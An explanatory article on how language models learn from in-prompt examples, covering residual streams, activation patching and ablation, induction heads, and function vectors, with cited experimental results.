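# How Language Models Learn from Examples in the Prompt: Function Vectors and Power-Law Learning Curves

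## In-context learning and how its workings are studied

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task better because its prompt contains examples of the task, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →", a reasonably capable model will usually continue with "small". If the prompt is only "big →", nothing in it favours "small" over "bigger", "data" or the French for "big". Each example pair in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot, and the final input, here "big", is called the query.

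A conventional machine-learning system learns a new task when a training procedure adjusts its weights on examples. Here the weights are the same for both prompts but the answer differs, so whatever the model has gained from the three pairs can only be in the temporary values it computes while it processes the text. The gain can be large. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on six simple tasks such as antonyms, national capitals and English-to-French translation. They kept only queries that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations. With no demonstrations, it answered 5.5% of those queries correctly. When the researchers shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that no consistent relation linked inputs to outputs, it answered 39.1% correctly. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come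 from things that survive shuffling, such as the format of the prompt and the kind of word that counts as an answer.

In their course notes *In-context Learning*, Atkinson and Harsha (2024) date the modern study of in-context learning to GPT-3 (2020), which did well on many language benchmarks from prompts alone. GPT-2 had shown early signs of the ability.

### What a transformer computes

The models in this literature are almost all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1 (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the model's size, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J).

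A layer adds to the vector that it receives and never simply overwrites it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the total after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the amounts that the two parts of layer $k$ add: its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace a single term and let the layers above recompute their own contributions from the altered total. Most of the experiments in this field come down to that.

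After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model therefore also predicts what follows "hot", but the answer to the query comes from the last position.

An attention head carries information from one position to another. At position $t$ it assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one; the weights are positive and sum to one. It then adds to the stream at $t$

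$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s} \, W_O W_V \, h_s$$

Here $A_{t,s}$ is the weight on position $s$, $h_s$ is the residual stream at that position, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ select part of that stream and transform it into what the head writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that where a head reads, which $A$ determines, is separable from what it copies, which the matrices determine. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and write quite different things. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, which work in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

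The MLP applies the same transformation to each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often recall facts and build new features out of old ones.

"hot → cold" can influence the prediction after "big →" only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It would make the same prediction after every arrow in the antonym prompt, whatever word came before the arrow. Because only attention moves information between tokens, Todd and colleagues looked only at attention heads when searching for the components that carry task information. This restriction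 is sensible for finding out how the task information reaches the end of the prompt, but it leaves open how much the MLPs contribute to later steps, such as finding the opposite of "big".

### Two measures that share a name

Both of the usual measures of in-context learning start from the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The logarithm of this probability is the log-probability, and the loss is its negative:

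$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is 3.0, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly after a fixed number of demonstrations. For example, if a model is given 100 prompts, each with ten antonym pairs and a new query, and its top choice is right on 80 of them, its ten-shot accuracy on antonyms is 80%. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured few-shot accuracy this way on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt.

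The other measure needs no tasks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, observed that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones, and treated this improvement as in-context learning in a general sense. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt renamed it the token-loss difference and reversed the subtraction so that a higher number means more improvement. If a model's loss over thousands of passages averages 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the token-loss difference is 0.4, which means that the probability on the correct token is typically about one and a half times as high at the later position.

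Olsson and colleagues say they chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The 500th token is near the end of their 512-token passages, and by the 50th a reader can already tell the language and type of document. Other positions did not change their conclusions. They preferred this measure because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, but acknowledged that it cannot isolate any particular behaviour. A late token in a news article may be easy to predict because a name has already appeared three times, or because the subject is clear by then. Neither has much to do with working out from three example pairs that the task is to give antonyms. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling some heads harms one measure much more than the other, so authors need to specify which measure they mean by "in-context learning".

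A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how the improvement builds up. A learning curve plots performance against the number of demonstrations. Atkinson and Harsha define in-context learning by such a curve, as a loss that falls when the prompt gains examples of the task. If the probability of "small" is 0.02 with no demonstrations, 0.25 with one, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with ten, the loss is 3.9, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2. But if some other word still had a probability of 0.3 after one demonstration, the model's top answer would be wrong there and right at four, so accuracy on this query would jump from zero to one while the loss fell steadily. Whether learning from a prompt looks sudden or gradual therefore depends partly on whether the researcher plots accuracy or loss.

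### Patching and ablation

Measures of behaviour cannot identify which parts of the network are responsible. For that, researchers change an internal value and watch the output.

Activation patching replaces an activation (any value inside the network, such as one head's output or the residual stream at one layer and position) with its value from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations. A normal run of the second prompt gives a baseline. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, this time overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Repeating the procedure over layers, positions and heads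 gives a map of where the information is. Barez and colleagues put the size of the effect as

$$M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ is a number that the researcher computes from the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

The result of activation patching depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can reveal only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates the components that track the language, but misses those that recall the city because they are active in both runs. To study in-context learning, Todd and colleagues compare prompts with correct demonstrations to prompts with shuffled answers. Shuffling preserves the format but removes the relation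 between input and output. They then insert a head's average output from the intact prompts into a shuffled prompt. If this raises the probability of the correct answer, the head probably carries information about the relation.

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of importing one from a chosen prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with an average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Yin and Steinhardt use mean ablation because zeros can push the model into states it doesn't normally enter and harm its performance for reasons unrelated to the task.

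Patching and ablation test different things. If patching an activation into a spoiled run restores the right answer, this suggests that the activation is sufficient in that setting. If removing an activation from a good run destroys the answer, the activation was necessary. Suppose either of two heads can deliver the task alone. An experimenter who ablates them one at a time will see no harm and conclude that neither matters, even though patching either into a spoiled run restores the answer. If the task needs both heads, patching in only one does not restore the answer, but ablating either one destroys it.

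Redundancy occurs in real models, where researchers have found "backup" heads that contribute little until another head fails and then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect. A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a component is unused. Successful patches also need careful interpretation. An activation late in the network already contains the results of everything before it, so restoring it can repair the answer without showing which earlier components were responsible.

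### Why reading the task off an activation is weaker evidence

An easier way to look for a task inside a model is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to name the task from the model's activations on prompts for several tasks. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the task. Barez and colleagues explain that this does not show that the model uses the information, because it may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect downstream, or the probe may be relying on some other property that happens to vary with the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of the field, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

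Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, give a clear example of information that can be read from an activation but makes no difference there. In a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, a simple probe could tell which of eight tasks a prompt demonstrated, with 100% accuracy, from the activation at the last token of the demonstrations. Yet when they replaced that activation with the average from a different task, the model did not switch to the other task at any of the 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero at a middle layer did no harm either. When they replaced the activations at all the demonstration tokens at once, at layer 8, the model switched in 96% of trials for one pair of tasks. When they replaced only the activations at the demonstrations' answers, the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%. The preprint is small and its tasks are very simple, so its broader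 theory of how models store tasks deserves caution. The failed single-token replacements are also little evidence about the final token of the prompt, which Cheng and Zhang did not test in this way.

Activations can also affect a prediction when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their middle layers, patching an object's activations could flip the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. An intervention can therefore show that an activation matters without showing what it represents.

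### Four views and the questions that divide them

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of how a language model uses demonstrations in the prompt to produce an answer. The first attributes this ability mostly to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the second, a small set of heads produces a function vector, a compact representation of the task that causes later layers to carry it out. The third focuses on the learning curve and holds that error falls gradually, following a power law in the number of demonstrations. The fourth, the Bayesian account, holds that the model learned a set of tasks in training and uses the demonstrations to infer which one it faces.

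The accounts based on copying and function vectors describe parts of the network, so they do not necessarily conflict with the power law or inference over known tasks, which describe behaviour. A model could infer the task in a roughly Bayesian way, store the result in a function vector, and have errors that fall roughly as a power law.

Researchers disagree about which attention heads few-shot performance depends on, and about whether a function vector represents the task itself or something more limited, such as the kind of answer the task requires. They also have not settled what inside the model determines the shape of the learning curve.

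## The view that induction heads do the work by matching and copying

Some in-context learning is plain repetition. If "Dursley" has already followed "Mrs" twice in a novel, a model can predict it the third time by checking what came after "Mrs" before, even if the name never appeared in its training data. Induction heads make this kind of prediction. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021, in two-layer transformers without MLPs. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads, and others that match more loosely, account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

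### The two-head circuit

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Its rule is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In the text "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", with each word treated as one token, "Mrs" is A and "Dursley" is B.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At "Dursley", it records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs". This record occupies a separate part of the stream, so later layers can still read "Dursley" itself.

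The induction head is in a later layer. Like any head, it sets its attention weights by comparing a vector computed at the current position $t$ with a vector computed at each position $s$, which researchers call the key:

$$A_{t,s} \propto \exp\left( (W_Q h_t) \cdot (W_K h_s) \right)$$

The model learns the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ during training (the formula omits a scaling constant). In an induction head, $W_Q$ extracts the identity of the current token, and $W_K$ extracts each position's record of the token before it. At the second "Mrs", the product is largest for "Dursley", because the token before it is "Mrs". The head attends to "Dursley" and copies it into the stream at the current position, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

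The rule works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training. A one-layer model cannot implement it, because without the earlier head, the residual stream at "Dursley" contains no information about the preceding word.

This description is slightly idealised even for the smallest models. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention patterns of such heads with perfect versions. Exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple pattern that attended to exact matches and the first token avoided about 65% of the corresponding increase. Allowing matches on the last two tokens added another 10%.

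### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, because tracing this mechanism through the weights is impractical in models with many layers and MLPs. They give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Knowledge of language does not help the model predict random tokens, but it can predict the second copy from the first. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching. Its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to, which they call copying.

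For $n$ random tokens given twice, the prefix-matching part is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} A_{t,\,t-n+1}$$

or the average attention that each token in the second copy pays to the right place. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use 50 random tokens repeated four times and average over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98.

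The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but ignores its output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of a network back to the training examples that formed them, reports that an attention-only score was worse at finding the examples that promote induction heads than a measure that included the head's output. Crosbie and Shutova defend the simpler score by arguing that many heads copy, whereas high prefix matching is specific to induction heads.

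### Evidence from training and from removing heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the larger ones had 13 million to 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. High-scoring induction heads appeared in these models during the same period, while one-layer models showed no such rise and developed no such heads.

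The change also produced the errors expected from a copying rule. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

The simultaneous appearance of induction heads and in-context learning is only a correlation. It could mislead because, as Olsson and colleagues suggest, the window may be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. For the larger models, they also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so the timing is less exact. In-context learning may also keep changing while the token-loss difference stays constant, since predictions at the 50th token keep improving and the same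 gain becomes harder to achieve from a better starting point.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

where each head learns its own $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. This gives an induction head the information that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to supply. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the ability to match on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump. It does not rule out additional mechanisms in larger models.

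Their strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, they removed induction heads one at a time and found that these heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Removing the heads also reduced the difference in small models with MLPs, but the size of that reduction is harder to interpret because removing a head can disturb an MLP that depends on its usual input. They did not run ablations on the larger models because of the cost. They grade their evidence as follows.

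| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on correlation and on the similarity of training curves across model sizes. In-context learning is also measured throughout as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Induction heads could account for most of that difference while contributing little on a prompt of antonym pairs.

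### A network small enough to explain the jump

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the sudden gain on a task with explicit demonstrations. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. It receives eight item-label pairs and then a new item, which it must label. Items are noisy versions of a fixed set of classes, and each class has one of 32 labels. In the standard training sequences, at least one of the eight items shares the new item's class. The network can therefore succeed by memorising the label of every class in its weights or by looking the label up in the sequence. Reddy separated these strategies by testing on classes that had never appeared in training, where only looking up works.

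Whether the network memorised labels or looked them up in the sequence depended on the training data. It relied more on lookup when there were more classes, when items within a class varied more, and when items of the same class recurred within a sequence. Each of these conditions makes memorising harder or the sequence more informative. When the frequency of a class was inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with words in natural language, the network memorised the most common classes and also learned to look labels up. These conditions resemble ordinary text, in which many rare words cluster in particular documents.

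Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned only to guess one of the eight labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, the head in the first layer began attending to the preceding token, and the head in the second layer began attending from the new item to the correct label. Reddy then replaced both attention layers with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers, one for each attention pattern, and the reduced model showed the same jump and dependence on the data.

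A further simplification shows why the change is sudden. With $N$ pairs, the share of attention on the correct label is approximately

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = \alpha \, \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of previous-token attention and $\alpha$ the strength of matching. Let $N = 8$. If $\alpha$ is 9 and $\beta$ is 0, the correct label gets 15% of the attention. If $\beta$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0, it gets 6%, the same as with no learning at all. With both changes it gets 99.7%. Neither head is worth much without the other, so training has little to reinforce until both begin to form, and after that each makes the other more useful. The slow phase helps too, because it prepares the classifier to use whatever label the attention delivers. When Reddy removed the benefit of guessing by using only eight labels, all of which appeared in every sequence,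 just two of six training runs learned to look labels up.

The circuit demonstrably produces the jump here, which makes it more plausible that it also causes the jump in larger models' training curves. Reddy cautions, however, that larger models may use other mechanisms.

### From exact to approximate matching

Demonstrations rarely contain the query itself, so induction heads can explain few-shot learning only if they also match tokens that are merely similar. Olsson and colleagues write this extended rule as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. The circuit could do this without extra components, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ compare the vectors that earlier layers produce. If those layers give "temple" and its German translation similar vectors, the two will match.

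The result is a nearest-neighbour method, in which the model finds the demonstration whose input is most like the query and uses its answer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this kind of circuit and includes the general case, in which the model copies $f(x_i)$ from the closest known $x_i$ as its best guess for $f(x)$. More demonstrations make a close neighbour more likely, so this account also predicts that they improve performance.

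In their 13-billion-weight model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test and also match more abstract patterns. One attends between matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence, despite differences in word order. Another works on lists such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the correct type, and it often skips lines of the wrong type that share a word. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not remove the heads to test whether the model's answers depended on them.

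Crosbie and Shutova ran that test in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring 1% or 3% of heads with averages, did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers, and compared the effects. In one task, the model labels four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternate two letters and "Bar" if they are random. With ten demonstrations, Llama was right 91.3% of the time. Replacing the top 1%, about ten heads, reduced this to 59.7% (guessing gives 50%), while replacing random heads reduced it to 85.9%. InternLM's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% with the top heads replaced and to 86.9% with random heads replaced.

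Some tasks required looser matching, such as telling fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs when the demonstrations contained no close repeats of the query. Llama's accuracy after ten demonstrations was 99.4%. Removing the top 1% of heads lowered it only to 96.2%, but removing the top 3% lowered it to 69.4%. Removing a random 3% left it at 98.3%. The effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks, though less consistently. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of the demonstrations, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Llama showed no such difference on hate speech detection.

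Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In the alternating-letters task this lowered Llama's accuracy to 65.3%, so most of the damage from removing the top 1% of heads came from losing that attention pattern. In InternLM, blocking often did more harm than removal, perhaps because a blocked head still adds output based on the wrong positions. They ran this experiment only on the artificial tasks.

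Copying also depends on other components, however. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models. Removing the top induction head reduced a score for copying from the prompt, but removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by as much or more. An MLP is much larger than a head, so the comparison is uneven.

### One name for a circuit and a behaviour

"Induction head" can mean either part of the two-head circuit or any head that passes the random-token test. Barez and colleagues reserve "induction circuit" for the pair, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines induction heads themselves as a circuit of at least two heads. In the essay *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research warns that readers often combine findings about the mechanism in small models with findings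 about its importance in large ones, as though one study had shown both.

Language models can copy from the prompt without relying on the usual induction-head mechanism. Olsson and colleagues themselves found signs that GPT-2 can do so by copying the position of an earlier occurrence and moving one place forward. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built a dedicated copying component into its models. On sequences of 128 random tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied better.

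Passing the test also reveals little about what a head does on real text. In random tokens, repetition is almost the only pattern to exploit, so a head with a richer function may fall back on copying. The *Some common confusion about induction heads* essay gives an example from GPT-2 small, in which four heads score high on both prefix matching and copying. When the model predicts which of two people a sentence will name next, two of these heads write the name directly, and the other two send information to them through other heads. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author also reports heads that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction test.

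Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because they could not analyse the weights of large models. In their small attention-only models, the behavioural scores agreed well with measures computed from the weights. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment adds support by linking performance to a particular attention pattern on the task itself. It does not show how the heads compute that pattern, and they acknowledge that they identified the heads by behaviour alone. The evidence for large models therefore concerns heads that match and copy, and does not establish which circuit produces that behaviour.

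### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

The prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, big →" is a harder case. An induction head at the final arrow could find the most similar demonstration, perhaps "tall → short", and copy its answer. But copying can't produce the right answer, "small", because that word is not in the prompt.

The experiments that support this view mostly test cases where the answer already appears in the prompt. In Reddy's tests of lookup, the correct label is always in the sequence, and in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, every answer is a label, such as "Foo" or "Yes", that appears in the demonstrations. These results show that induction heads help a model choose among answers it has been shown, but not that they help it produce a new one.

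Olsson and colleagues answer that the head may copy a more abstract representation instead of the word itself, and that later layers turn this representation into the right token. Their translation head fits this description. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and it does not always raise the probability of the correct word directly, which they suspect is because later layers must process its output.

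Translation suits this view, though, because the English sentence contains the meaning of the next German word. The head can retrieve that meaning, and the rest of the network can express it in German. The antonym prompt contains nothing that means "small". "Cold", "short" and "late" have little in common except their relation to the words before them, and the model has to extract that relation and apply it to "big". That step needs a component that carries the relation, and the leading candidates are the heads that produce function vectors. Induction heads could still help by retrieving the demonstrated answers, which indicate that an adjective or adverb should follow. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the function vector heads emerged later in training than induction heads.

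## The view that a function vector carries the task

To answer the antonym prompt with "small", a model must represent the relation between the example words in a form it can apply to "big". In 2023, two groups independently reported finding such a representation and moving it from one prompt to another. Todd and colleagues built theirs from the outputs of a few attention heads and called it a function vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the entire residual stream at one layer and position and called it a task vector.

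On this view, in-context learning begins when attention heads in the early and middle layers read the demonstrations and write a compact description of the task at the last token of the prompt. Later layers then carry out the task on the query. Todd and colleagues compare the function vector to a function reference in a programming language, which a program can use to call a function but which does not contain the function's code. The model's weights would already contain the knowledge that "small" is the opposite of "big", and the demonstrations would only cause the model to retrieve it.

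### How to extract and insert a function vector

Todd and colleagues first averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added that average at the same position in prompts with no demonstrations. Adding it at layer 12 made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contained something that causes the model to perform the task, along with everything else the first 12 layers had computed at that position. To isolate the useful part, they looked for the attention heads that supply it.

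They start from a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts for each task $t$. Each prompt has ten correct demonstrations, and the model answers its query correctly. If $a_j(p)$ is what head $j$ adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt $p$, the head's average output for the task is

$$\bar{a}_j^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_j(p)$$

The demonstrations and queries differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging tends to cancel whatever is specific to a particular word. It leaves what the prompts share, which includes their format as well as the task.

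The next step is to find out which heads matter. The researchers run a prompt $\tilde{p}$ with shuffled answers, replace the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_j(\tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_j := \bar{a}_j^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ in an ordinary run, and the first term is the same probability with the head's output replaced. The effect is called "indirect" because it measures how the demonstrations influence the answer through the head.

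They average this over 25 shuffled prompts per task and then over all tasks in a set $T$, which gives the average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_j = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde{P}_t|} \sum_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \mathrm{CIE}_j(\tilde{p})$$

For GPT-J, $T$ contains 18 tasks on which ten demonstrations help the model beat a strategy of always giving the most common answer. The researchers rank all 448 heads by this score and keep the top ten, because for most tasks additional heads bring little further improvement. In larger models they keep more, up to 100 in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The function vector is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs for the task:

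$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{H}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

Every task uses the same set of ten heads, $\mathcal{H}$. The heads' average outputs differ between tasks, so antonyms and French translation get different vectors.

To use the vector, they add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the network, which is layer 9 in GPT-J:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

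The chosen heads are in several layers, so the sum combines outputs that the model would normally add at different depths. Todd and colleagues justify this by pointing out that all heads write into the same stream and that earlier research had swapped adjacent layers of a transformer with little effect.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, and a residual stream of two numbers. On two correct antonym prompts, head A writes (2.0, 0.5) and (1.6, 0.7) at the last token, so its average output is (1.8, 0.6). The researcher then runs the shuffled prompt "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, big →", and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10. Fixing head A's output at (1.8, 0.6) raises the probability to 0.34, so the head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.24. The effect is 0.16 on a second shuffled antonym prompt, so head A's mean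 effect for antonyms is 0.20. If its mean effect on the only other task is 0.10, its average indirect effect across the two tasks is 0.15.

Suppose head B scores 0.09 and head C scores 0.01, and the researcher keeps A and B. Head B's average output on the antonym prompts is (−0.3, 1.1), so the antonym vector is (1.5, 1.7). In the new prompt "big →", the stream at the arrow is (0.4, −1.0) at the chosen layer. The researcher adds the antonym vector to it, which gives (1.9, 0.7), and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model's top answer is then "small", the vector has worked for this query.

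In GPT-J, the ten heads that the real procedure selects attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations ("cold", "short" and "late" in the antonym prompt). An induction head would also attend to these positions, but some of the ten do not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### Performing tasks without demonstrations

Todd and colleagues tested more than 40 fairly simple tasks in models with 6 to 70 billion weights. Their main results come from the six tasks used for the GPT-J baselines given earlier, which also include capitalisation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives average accuracy on these six tasks before and after adding the function vector.

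| Model | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% means the vector recovers a bit more than half of what GPT-J can do with real examples. Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other queries. If the right answer takes several tokens, they check only the first, which makes the test slightly easier.

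The vector works much better with shuffled demonstrations, which already supply the format and the kind of answer, than with none. Without demonstrations, accuracy also varies widely by task, and in one set of tests it ranged from 19.7% on past tenses to 83.2% on national capitals. On 34 additional tasks, accuracy without demonstrations averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

Building the function vector from particular heads worked better than using the average residual stream. When the researchers added GPT-J's average residual stream instead of the function vector, accuracy reached 79.5% with shuffled demonstrations but only 9.5% with none.

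The vector also works outside the question-and-answer format it comes from. Across 20 other prompt formats, with different labels and separators, it raised GPT-J's average accuracy without demonstrations from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results differed considerably between formats. These formats were all open-ended, however, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of a task are nearly orthogonal.

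In a harder test, the researchers inserted a word into an ordinary sentence such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', added the antonym vector at the end and at each newly generated token, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. GPT-J produced it 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Even after a prompt for a synonym, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases with the vector, compared with 2.4% without it.

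The demonstrations used for the translation vector translated single words, but with the vector added, GPT-J occasionally continued a whole English sentence in French. This is reasonable behaviour for a model in which "translate this word" and "write in French" overlap, but it means the vector does not always specify the demonstrated task exactly.

These tests show that the vector is often enough to make a model perform the task, but not that the model depends on the same heads when its prompt contains real demonstrations.

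### Why boosting likely answers is not enough

Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that a function vector does more than two simpler explanations suggest. The first explanation is that it is a fixed offset between word vectors. Researchers have long known that some relations between words correspond to such offsets, so that adding one offset to a country's vector gives roughly the vector of its capital. The second is that the function vector just makes every capital city more likely, and the query determines which one the model gives.

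Antonyms provide the first, because they go both ways. Suppose that some offset $v$ turned each word's vector into the vector of its opposite. Then

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}} \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would have to be zero and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. A fixed offset between word vectors therefore can't produce antonyms. Yet the same function vector makes the model turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", so the layers above it must combine it with the query in a more complicated way than addition.

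The second reason is that function vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers. Their effect is largest in early and middle layers and then falls sharply, most steeply in the largest models. If the vector directly raised the scores of the right answers, adding it near the output should work too, because the residual stream would carry an earlier addition there unchanged. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computations in the middle layers that perform the task. They contrast this with word-vector offsets that other researchers had found in transformers, which work best in late layers and have little effect in early ones. But part of the decline may occur because the residual stream often grows as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed size can matter less later on.

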